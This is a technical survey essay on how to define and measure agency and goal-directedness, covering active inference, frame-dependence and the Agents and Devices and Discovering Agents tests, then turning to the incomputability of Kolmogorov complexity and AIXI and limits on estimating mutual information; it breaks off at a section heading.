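Levine compares utility maximisation with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's goal is a probability distribution g over observations. An animal whose g puts nearly all its weight on a body temperature of 37°C finds being cold surprising, and acts to avoid the surprise. The agent prefers policies with a low value of

Σ E[−log₂ g(x_t)] − Σ I(z_t; x_t),

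where x_t is the observation at step t and z_t the hidden state. The first sum is the expected surprise relative to the goal, and the second is the mutual information that the observations will carry about the hidden states.

Without the second sum, this is expected-utility maximisation with u = Σ log₂ g(x_t). The thermostat's rewards of 0 for cold, 1 for warm and 0.3 for hot translate into goal probabilities of about 0.24, 0.47 and 0.29, whose logarithms differ by the same amounts as the rewards. Any bounded utility for single observations translates this way, but a utility for whole trajectories may not. The goal distribution can't distinguish a warm room from a warmed sensor, for example.

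The information term can change which option the agent prefers. Suppose an agent will take one last reading in one of two rooms. In the first, the reading will certainly be warm, so it reveals nothing. In the second, it will be warm if the boiler is sound and hot if it is faulty. These are equally likely, so the reading carries 1 bit about the boiler. The expected surprise is 1.08 bits in the first room and 1.43 in the second. A utility maximiser chooses the first room, since no later decision could use the information. The active predictor subtracts the information from the expected surprise, so it chooses the second room, which scores 1.43 − 1 = 0.43 against 1.08 for the first.

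Multiplying all the rewards by 10 before translating them increases the difference in expected surprise from 0.35 to 3.5 bits, and the active predictor switches to the first room. This change would make no difference in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, because the unit of utility is arbitrary there. In active inference, the unit determines how much of its goal the agent will give up for one bit.

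The information term has two uses. Critics of an earlier version, in which agents simply minimised surprise, objected that such an agent would seek out a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. A goal distribution gives the agent a reason to leave if it wants something the room lacks, and the information term adds another reason, because the agent can learn nothing there. The term also rewards exploration one step ahead, which takes much less computation than planning how every possible reading might improve later decisions. But it doesn't distinguish useful information from useless information. If somebody tosses a coin behind a curtain before every step, and the coin is part of the agent's model, the term counts each look behind the curtain as 1 bit, however many times the agent has looked before.

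## When does a physical system count as an agent with goals?

Decision theories take an agent's options, beliefs and goals as given. With a physical system such as a thermostat, we first have to decide whether it is an agent at all. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed conditions for this in 2009, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) restates them in four parts. An agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal.

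A thermostat seems to meet all four conditions. Its case separates it from the room, its own circuit sends the signal to the heater, it has a temperature to maintain, and its signal depends on the temperature reading in a way that serves this goal. It does less well on the original three conditions, which *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026) summarises as individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Those conditions require a system to mark itself off from its surroundings and determine its own goals. The thermostat's case was made by a factory, whereas a living cell builds its own membrane, and the thermostat's owner chose the temperature.

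### Why the verdict depends on a reference frame

Abel and colleagues argue that checking any of the four conditions requires first making a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. They call the set of these choices a reference frame.

A theorist must choose where to draw the boundary between an agent and its environment. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person using a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Nan Jiang showed in 2019 that moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is optimal. Suppose a thermostat's circuit always sends the right signal, but the relay that switches the heater does the opposite 10% of the time. The agent acts perfectly in unreliable surroundings if the relay counts as part of the environment, but it does the wrong thing 10% of the time if the relay counts as part of the agent.

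Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes one includes. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall, while a bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats. A thermostat's signal comes from its circuit, but the cold air triggered it and the owner set the dial. If a causal model leaves out the air and the owner, the thermostat may look like the origin of the signal. If the model includes them, the thermostat may look like a link in a chain.

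Goals are the hardest condition because any behaviour fits some goal, a problem that also arises for Kosoy's measure of intelligence. Abel and colleagues give an extreme case from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, all policies earn the same total and are therefore optimal, so the zero reward function is consistent with anything a system does.

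Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. The thermostat adapts in a frame that counts any change in output, because its output changes with the reading, but not in a frame that counts only changes in how it responds to a given reading, because that response is always the same. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh argued similarly in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

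Since agency requires all four conditions, a single different choice can change whether a system counts as an agent. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and have not yet defined a reference frame mathematically. They expect their conclusion to hold even if the definition of agency changes. The original wording gives some reason to doubt this, since it was meant to let the system draw its own boundary. But an observer would still have to decide which of a cell's processes count as drawing that boundary.

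### Agent or device?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that people attribute goals to things because this helps predict them. He called this the intentional stance. Someone can predict a falling stone from the laws of physics, but it is easier to predict a chess player by assuming that they want to win and know the rules. Levine notes that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

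Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this idea into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives its next output, and an agent by a goal that it usually pursues as well as it can. Each class contains many candidates with prior weights. Averaging over the candidates gives the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, M_d, and if it is an agent, M_g. If the two classes are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

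P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon. The table gives the surprise of several trajectories under each explanation, converted to bits, so a lower number means a better explanation.

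| Movement of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to a balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93.0 | 132.9 |
| The same, if agents may switch goals | 93.0 | 43.7 |

For the straight route, the agent explanation is 9.9 bits better than the device explanation, which makes it about 940 times as likely. One goal explains every move on that route, while a device would need a separate rule for each situation. Even the inefficient route counts as an agent's, because the balloon was hard to reach.

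In the last two rows, the same trajectory makes the triangle almost certainly a device if an agent must keep a single goal throughout, but almost certainly an agent if agents may occasionally change goals. The random moves show another limit of the method. Guessing each of 100 moves among four directions takes 200 bits, and neither explanation does better than that, but the calculation allows only these two explanations and gives "device" a 92% probability.

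Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because describing its mechanism ("if it is too cold, start heating") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the temperature near the setting"). They see a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, even though it only reacts to the current position. The network's goal can be stated in a few words, whereas its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

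The result depends heavily on how each description is penalized. A device program can contain a planner and a goal, so if only program length counts, describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. Orseau and colleagues therefore also consider penalizing devices for computing time. But agents' planning time is not penalized, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for each goal's length, though the theory does not determine that factor of two. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) adds that Orseau and colleagues tested the method only in small gridworlds.

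### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

Orseau's method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does the same thing as an agent trying to block it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit meets the definition because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

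The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the change will set off to the left.

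The experimenter then runs two more checks, first making the mouse's position independent of its choice. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice or the cheese, it had been adapting its choice for the sake of the consequences. Next, the experimenter makes finding cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse should then ignore changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that performs such checks on every variable and labels each one as a decision, a goal or neither.

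An installed thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it won't adapt if somebody alters the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a trained policy with fixed weights usually fails the test, while the process that trains it passes. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight into where simple agents get their goals. Oddly, it also means that if a plumber chose the rock to fit the pipe, the rock and the plumber's choice together form an agent, while an identical rock that fell in does not.

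The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. A common reinforcement learning design has an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. In a detailed model, the test finds two agents, because the actor tries to pick actions the critic rates highly and the critic tries to make accurate estimates. In a coarser model, it finds one agent that tries to get reward. Both models are accurate, but a modeller who uses the detailed one and doesn't count the actor as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence the reward.

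Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm labels everything correctly if all agents respond optimally to every experiment and several other assumptions hold. One of these assumptions fails when a person and a robot share a goal, and the algorithm then counts them as a single agent. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out whether the mouse gets the cheese, the algorithm will label the mouse's position as the goal.

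### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

Kenton's test gives a yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. To avoid assuming that an agent is any good at pursuing its goal, they consider every level of success that is possible. For each level they find the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. They then choose whichever of these policies, m, best predicts the system. For a single decision among n actions, the score in bits is

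max over m of E[log₂ m(action | situation)] + log₂ n.

MacDermott and colleagues call this maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their example, a mouse sees where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which leaves an average surprise of 0.72 bits, compared with 1 bit for a random guess. The mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.19 out of 0.69.) Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score. A mouse that goes the wrong way 80% of the time also scores 0.28, because the measure concerns how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. A system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect.

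The score depends on the details of the goal. Suppose a thermostat makes one decision after a reading that is equally likely to be cold or warm. Its goal concerns only the next reading, which is worth 0 if cold and 1 if warm.

| Policy | Score if hot is worth 0.3 | Score if hot is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Heat only when cold | 0.17 | 1 |
| Heat unless hot | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary thermostat switches off when the room is warm, which makes sense only if hot is worse than cold. A modeller can therefore reverse which thermostat seems more goal-directed by changing the value assigned to hot. The score also depends on where the modeller draws the thermostat's boundary. If hot is worth −1, counting the relay that fails 10% of the time as part of the ordinary thermostat lowers its score from 1 to 0.53.

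When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of goals. They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent walks towards a target while wind may blow it towards a cliff. Both scores fell towards zero as they made the agent act more randomly. When they enlarged the target, an optimal agent's score on the true goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. Its score with an unknown goal stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target, so a narrower goal than the true one predicted its behaviour well.

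The modeller has to limit the class of goals. If goals may refer to a policy's own actions, any policy that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, because it perfectly meets the goal of acting as it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. But the score may be misleadingly low if the modeller leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores because that move can take them to different parts of the world.

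### Measuring the result

Yudkowsky proposed in 2008 to measure optimisation by its result alone. An observer ranks all possible outcomes by some preference and finds the share that are at least as good as the actual one. The optimisation power in bits is −log₂ of that share. If 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least as good as the actual one, the optimisation power is 10 bits.

The measured amount of optimisation depends on how one weights the possible outcomes. Suppose a heating system has ten valves, each open or closed, and a plumber finds the only arrangement that heats the whole house. If all 1,024 arrangements count equally, the plumber has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. But if six of the valves spring back to the correct position by themselves, and only the other four are equally likely to be open or closed, the right arrangement would have come about by chance with probability 1/16, so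 the result counts as 4 bits. The 10-bit figure measures how rare the arrangement is among all those possible, while the 4-bit figure is a better guide to what the plumber contributed. Both figures also depend on the preference used to rank the outcomes.

In 2020 Flint proposed a physical definition of an optimising system: any part of the universe whose state predictably moves towards one of a few target configurations, from a wide range of starting points and even if disturbed on the way. A heated room with a working thermostat qualifies, and so does a marble in a bowl, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside and returns there after a push.

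Flint's definition treats the whole room as the optimising system, so he doesn't have to separate the thermostat from its environment. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part is the agent. Flint suggested looking for a part that can redirect the system. Turning the thermostat's dial sends the room towards a new temperature, whereas changing where a marble in a bowl settles requires a different bowl. Kenton and colleagues reply that intervening almost anywhere changes the outcome. A new heater or an open window would also change the room's final temperature, so the theorist still needs a reason to single out the dial.

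### What broad competence implies

A definition based on behaviour can support interesting theorems, such as the one Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). They consider an agent that makes a decision after someone has changed part of its environment and told it about the change. If the agent does nearly as well as possible after every change in a large family, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything in the environment that affects its success.

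The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one action to another. Levine explains it with an agent that chooses between two medical treatments. Suppose treatment A cures a fraction c of patients if a hidden variable is 1, and none otherwise. Treatment B always brings partial relief, worth half as much as a cure. An experimenter sets the hidden variable to 1 with probability α, so A is worth αc and B is worth 0.5. If the agent switches from B to A at α = 0.625, then 0.625c = 0.5, so the agent must be treating c as 0.8. Richens and Everitt's algorithm locates the switch point by trying many random mixtures of two interventions and counting how often the agent takes a given action. Repeating this for other pairs of interventions reveals the remaining probabilities and which variables affect which.

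For a perfect agent, the recovered model is exact, apart from rare coincidences such as two effects that cancel out. For an agent that falls slightly short of perfect, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens, Everitt and Abel later proved a similar result for agents that pursue goals with many steps. From such an agent's policy, one can estimate the probabilities with which actions change the environment's state. If each goal is a chain of n smaller goals, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so goals with 100 times as many steps give estimates 10 times as accurate. This holds even for agents that usually fail.

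These theorems are a strong point in favour of behavioural definitions by Carnap's standard of fruitfulness. The rewired thermostat suggested that an agent needs to track what its actions do to keep succeeding when their effects change. The theorems make this precise without assuming anything about how the agent works inside. For the same reason, they don't show how the agent represents the model, or whether it does so at all, as Levine points out about the first theorem. The first theorem also covers only decisions that don't alter the relevant parts of the environment.

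The experimenter also has to know the agent's goal. In the medical example, a switch at 0.625 could come from an agent that believes c is 0.8 and values relief at 0.5, or from one that believes c is 0.64 and values relief at 0.4. Without further assumptions, the experimenter cannot in general separate the goal from the model, however much behaviour they observe.

### Can prediction choose the frame?

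Frame-dependence is less troubling if some frames are clearly better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that the intentional stance could lead to a rule for choosing frames by how well they predict or explain, although they don't develop one. Such a rule would exclude some of their own examples. The zero reward function fits every behaviour only because it makes all actions equally good, so it predicts nothing and always scores zero on MacDermott's measure. They also mention a rock whose goal is to convince observers that it is a rock, but that goal adds nothing to what physics already predicts.

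Prediction alone can't rule out the goal of performing exactly the actions the system performs. A modeller can exclude goals about actions, as MacDermott and colleagues do, or penalise complicated goals, as Kosoy does. To penalise complicated goals, the modeller must also choose a reference machine or some other standard of simplicity.

The best frame also depends on what someone wants to predict. Normally, "it signals 'on' when the room is cold" and "it keeps the room warm" predict a thermostat's behavior equally well. If somebody might connect it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the first is better because only it will still be true. If the owner is about to replace it with an unfamiliar brand, the second is better because it will probably be true of the new one, even if that one works differently inside. The observer's computing power also matters. Someone who can run AlphaGo's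 network can predict its moves without considering its goal, but for a person watching the game, the goal of winning is by far the best guide.

Once someone has specified the observer, the situations to predict and the penalty for complexity, it is a matter of fact which frame predicts best. This seems a good answer to the objection that frames are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that agency is independent of frames. The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring. Two physicists who disagree about an object's speed can convert one figure into the other if they know their relative motion, but nobody has a comparable formula for converting judgments about agency between frames.

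Perhaps no single frame will suit every purpose. The forum essay *We are confused about agency* compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles but works through many different mechanisms. One reader replied that people could have said the same about biology before Darwin, when its most important principle had not yet been discovered.

### Looking inside the system

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that behaviour is the wrong basis for identifying agents, because the best poker player can lose through bad luck and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. They also object that Abel's view makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system.

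Kagan and colleagues sort systems into three classes. A Class I system reacts to its current input without memory, and its input can be worked out from its output, apart from some noise. A Class II system transforms its input in a way that loses information, and may remember past inputs, but it always follows the same rule. A Class III system's own activity changes the rule it follows. They consider Class III necessary for agency, though not sufficient. They put thermostats in Class I, even those that adjust their own threshold.

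The thermostat fits this scheme badly. Class I requires that the input can be recovered from the output, but the signal "on" is the same whether the room is at 12°C or 15°C. Kagan and colleagues also list "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, although a bang-bang controller is one that switches between on and off.

It is also unclear whether looking inside a system avoids frames. Suppose a thermostat lowers its threshold by one degree whenever the room overheats. If the threshold is part of the rule, the rule changes and the thermostat seems to belong in Class III. But we can equally treat the threshold as a value the thermostat stores in memory. The thermostat then follows a single fixed rule, "heat if the reading is below the stored threshold, and lower the threshold after overheating", which puts it in Class II. Abel and colleagues found the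 same ambiguity in the condition of adaptation.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It starts from Kenton's definition and requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each capacity comes in degrees. A thermostat reacts but has no model and doesn't adapt. An advanced robotic gripper can adjust its policy when a finger becomes less responsive, and people can change their whole strategy. The world-model theorems suggest that these requirements overlap, because a system that adapts almost perfectly to enough changes must have a policy that determines a model of outcomes. The system's behaviour can't show whether it also represents that model internally.

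Ohmura and colleagues want to explain how an agent starts an action, rather than just being where something happens. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own actions in the sense usually assumed in debates about free will. They object that the intentional stance may predict behaviour at the lower levels without identifying what causes it.

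Ohmura and colleagues base their own account on large-scale quantities. A room's average temperature depends entirely on its molecules, so it can't change unless they do, and it is hard to see how it could cause their motion. But suppose a controller selects which relation between several averages to maintain, such as keeping the bedroom cooler than the kitchen. The current temperatures don't determine which relation it has selected, so the selection can follow laws of its own. Feedback then changes the motion of the molecules to maintain that relation. Ohmura and colleagues propose that something similar plays the role of "I" in a person.

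This describes a real difference between a controller that can change its target and one that can't, but it is less clear that the difference gives the higher level independent causal power. Something physical has to store the selection, and if the lower level includes that storage as well as the air in the rooms, the lower level determines the selection.

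## Which of these definitions can be computed?

An exact definition doesn't always give a way to find the value it defines. Sometimes no program can calculate the value. Sometimes a program could, but not within the lifetime of the universe. In other cases the arithmetic is easy, but nobody could ever collect enough data. The table separates four obstacles.

| Obstacle | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
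| Incomputable | No program always stops with the right answer | AIXI's choice of action |
| Computable only in the limit | A program can keep revising a guess that settles on the right answer, but nobody can tell in general when it has done so | Kolmogorov complexity |
| Too expensive | A program always stops with the right answer, but takes too many steps to be worth running | AIXItl, a limited version of AIXI |
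| Too few samples | No method gives a reliable answer from the data anyone could collect, whatever its computing power | Large amounts of mutual information |

The second obstacle is a milder form of the first. Both concern whole classes of inputs. For any given string, some program prints the string's Kolmogorov complexity, since the answer is a number, but no single program does this for every string.

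### Why nobody can calculate K

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could. Adding perhaps a few hundred bits of instructions would make it go through all strings in order, calculate K for each, and print the first one whose complexity is above a million bits. The new program would be shorter than 11,000 bits, but it would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. A longer original program would lead to the same contradiction, because one could replace the million with a larger number, which takes very few extra bits to write down.

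A program can still approximate K from above. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and records the length of the shortest one that has printed the string so far. This length never increases, and it eventually reaches K. But we can't generally know when it has, because a shorter program may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop.

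Universal intelligence has this problem too, because each environment's weight depends on its complexity. Finding a shorter program for an environment raises its weight, and in the earlier example with two environments, a one-bit difference was enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. A second difficulty is that the measure includes only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that there is no practical way to know whether a program will stay within that limit. In 2007 Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that was "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test", but theirs can't be one without changes.

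### How far AIXI is from being computable

AIXI is incomputable for any reference machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of AIXI*. They assume that a program can compute AIXI's actions, and construct an environment that runs this program. The environment gives no reward while the agent acts as the program predicts, and full reward at every step after the agent first deviates. This environment has some weight w in AIXI's prior, and its weight never falls below w because it predicts everything that happens. Deviating is therefore always worth at least w. But AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy, so the reward it expects from continuing to follow the program's predictions approaches zero and eventually falls below w. AIXI should then deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

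Some incomputable problems are harder than others. To guess whether a program stops, one can run the program, answering "no" until it stops and then switching to "yes". This guess changes at most once and ends up right, so the problem is computable in the limit. Determining whether a program stops on every input is harder, because no method of revising guesses always settles on the right answer. Logicians arrange such problems in levels called the arithmetical hierarchy. A machine at each level can use an imaginary device that solves the halting problem for the level below.

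The table gives upper limits that Leike and Hutter proved for agents with an infinite future and discounted rewards. An exactly optimal AIXI may belong to a lower level than the one shown, because they proved only a weaker lower limit on how hard it is to compute.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, original definition | Two levels above limit computable | One level above limit computable |
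| AIXI, revised definition | One level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Agent that knows its environment, which never ends | Limit computable | Computable |

An exactly optimal action is harder to compute because two actions may tie. If both have a value of 0.7312 to four decimal places, the next decimal place might separate them, or the values might be exactly equal, and no finite number of decimals can prove that they are equal. An agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of the best value can take either action.

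The original definition of AIXI counts rewards only in histories that go on forever, but some programs in AIXI's prior stop producing output, as if the world had ended. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts every reward received. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. The original AIXI chooses the 0.01, and the revised one chooses the 1. Having to check that a history goes on forever also makes the original AIXI harder to compute. On some reference machines, even a nearly optimal version of it isn't limit computable, whereas a nearly optimal version of the revised AIXI is limit computable on every machine.

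They argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise ordinary computers can't approach it and it "would be useless to guide practical research". Hutter had written earlier that some algorithm's outputs would converge to AIXI's action. The 2015 results show that whether this claim holds depends on the horizon, the definition of value and whether nearly optimal actions are good enough.

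Incomputability also affects what AIXI can learn. Meulemans and colleagues note that AIXI is too hard to compute to belong to its own set of hypotheses. The usual proof that its predictions become accurate therefore doesn't apply when its environment contains another AIXI.

Some definitions of optimal learning can't be satisfied even with unlimited computation. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define two versions of learning to act optimally across a broad class of environments. The strong version requires the agent's shortfall to vanish over time in every environment, and the weak version requires this only of its average shortfall. They prove that no agent, computable or not, can satisfy the strong version, but that an incomputable agent can satisfy the weak version under some kinds of discounting. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*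 (2016), describes an agent that satisfies the weak version and is limit computable.

### Running every short program

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes AIXItl, a computable substitute for AIXI. It uses fixed limits on program length (l), running time per step (t), and proof length. Every candidate program must output an action and an estimate of its expected reward. Before the agent starts, it checks every string up to the maximum proof length and keeps only the programs proved never to overestimate their expected reward. At each step, it runs all the remaining programs for time t, sets the estimate of any that haven't finished to zero, and takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

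The work per step is proportional to t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. If each takes 1,000 operations, a computer performing a billion billion operations per second needs about 40 million years to choose one action. A hundred bits is only about twelve characters of text, and each further bit doubles the time. Searching for proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

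AIXItl's claimed reward is at least as high as that of any program within the limits whose claim has a short enough proof. This does not guarantee that AIXItl acts at least as well as every such program. Suppose program A will earn 0.6 and has a proof of this, while program B will earn 0.9 but has a proof only that it will earn at least 0.5. AIXItl follows A because its proven reward is higher. Hutter doubts that acting well and justifying those actions well are completely separate in complex tasks, but acknowledges that a program may be unable to turn its reasons into a proven estimate in reasonable time. A program may also have to continue a plan that another program began, which he compares to taking over someone else's chess game.

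Hutter expected AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as all three limits increase. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), whether one can prove this depends on the strength of the proof system.

### The sampled intelligence test of 2011

Legg and Veness avoided calculating K by sampling environment programs at random. If each bit is set by a fair coin toss, a given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), so simple environments appear more often without anyone having to measure their complexity. The agent's score, which Legg and Veness called its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is its average reward over the sampled environments. An earlier test had found complexities by brute force, which for a 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion others.

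Their reference machine ran BF, a programming language with eight symbols, with an added instruction that writes a random symbol. They discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action, which removed about 10% of the programs. Instead of capping total reward, they used episodes of fixed length and kept each reward between −100 and 100. They also ran each program a second time with the sign of its rewards flipped, so that an agent that acts at random scores zero.

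Legg and Veness tested a random agent, an agent that usually repeats the action with the highest average reward so far, three versions of Q-learning, and MC-AIXI. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. MC-AIXI approximates AIXI with a limited memory and simulated futures. In episodes of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the order listed, from lowest score to highest, as Legg and Veness had expected. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents did worse. MC-AIXI also lost first place, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn, while the others kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per decision consistently raised its score.

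Changing the number of symbols on the machine's tape or the order of its outputs made no qualitative difference, but these were all variants of one machine. Legg and Veness were somewhat reassured that it was the first machine they had tried, but called it a single data point. Getting the hoped-for ranking is also weak evidence for the measure when the testers knew beforehand which ranking they wanted. Taking more samples wouldn't make the test measure universal intelligence, because the limit on computing time changes which environments count.

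Researchers have since tried to approximate the ideal agent as well as the test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, describes results suggesting that a large network trained to predict varied sequences could in principle approach the ideal universal predictor, and that prediction could account for most of what AIXI does. But Genewein and colleagues also say that neither AIXI nor the intelligence measure is computable, that brute-force approximations need rapidly growing resources for each improvement, and that this theory arguably hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. Interactive benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 avoid computing K by using environments that people designed, but these don't cover all computable environments.

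### The cost of exact inference and planning

Exact calculations in decision theory are hard even in much smaller worlds. To update its beliefs exactly, an agent must add up probabilities over every possible hidden state, and 100 yes-or-no variables give 2^100 states. Levine gives the amount of computation required as one reason for using approximate beliefs.

A Bayesian network reduces this burden by recording which variables depend directly on which others. Exact updating is quick if the connections form a tree, but Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that it is NP-hard for networks in general. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for NP-hard problems.

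A small network of random variables can represent any logical formula. For example, let A, B and C be fair coin tosses, and let D be true when "A or B" and "not A or C" are both true. Four of the eight possible outcomes make D true, so its probability is 1/2. In general, the probability of the last variable is above zero exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast method for calculating these probabilities would also solve a famously hard search problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard in the worst case.

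Planning is harder when the agent can't see the state of its environment. An agent that can see the state only needs to choose an action for each one, and an algorithm can find the best plan in polynomial time. Otherwise, the best action may depend on everything the agent has observed. A thermostat with three possible readings could produce about 3.5 billion different sequences of readings in 20 steps, and a complete plan has to cover them all. Leike and Hutter cite proofs that deciding whether any policy does better than a given score is PSPACE-complete, and so widely believed to be harder than any problem in NP, even if actions only gather information and never change the hidden state. If the horizon is infinite, the problem is undecidable.

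Discounting rewards and accepting a small error removes this undecidability. With a discount factor of 0.95, less than 1% of the total possible value lies more than 90 steps ahead, so a planner can ignore later steps. But the thermostat still has about 10⁴³ possible sequences of 90 readings, so the computation would take far too long to carry out.

These results are about worst cases. They rule out a general method that is always both exact and fast, and the definition of an expected-utility maximiser assumes that the agent has the results of such a method. They don't show that planning for an actual heating system is hard, because such a system has regularities that a planner can exploit.

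### How much mutual information can samples certify?

More computing power doesn't help when data is the bottleneck. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N pairs of values and reports a number that is, with at least 99% probability, no higher than the true mutual information, whatever the distribution. They prove that for N of at least 50, the reported number will, with at least 96% probability, be no more than

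2 ln N + 5

in natural units, which one divides by 0.693 to get bits. A million samples can therefore certify about 47 bits at most. The hashes of X and X + 1 share about 128 bits, and certifying that many would take at least 1.5 × 10¹⁸ samples, even for someone who could reverse the hash function.

A small sample isn't enough to distinguish a huge set of possible values from a merely large one. Suppose someone sees 1,000 values of X, each with an exact copy Y, and no value appears twice. If X is a random 256-bit string, the mutual information is 256 bits. If X is drawn from a fixed list of 100 million strings, it is only 26.6 bits. Drawing 1,000 values from that list would produce a repeat only about once in 200 attempts, so a cautious estimate can't be much higher than 26.6 bits in either case. The formula gives a ceiling of 27.1 bits for 1,000 samples.

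McAllester and Stratos found an error in an earlier paper's proof that a popular neural network estimator of mutual information needs only a polynomial number of samples. They suggest training one predictor with Y and one without it, using each to estimate an entropy, and subtracting one estimate from the other. This can give realistic values when mutual information is large, but it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the two entropy estimates may be too high by different amounts. V-usable information is also a difference of this form, but Xu and colleagues could guarantee their estimates because they limited the predictors and were no longer trying to measure mutual information itself.

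The theorem applies to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. An engineer who knows that a device copies its input can calculate the mutual information without any samples. Wentworth had this kind of argument in mind when his critics raised the problem of estimation. But his critics were worried about certifying that a leak is small, whereas McAllester and Stratos's ceiling applies to certifying that a dependence is large.

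### The best program for a given machine

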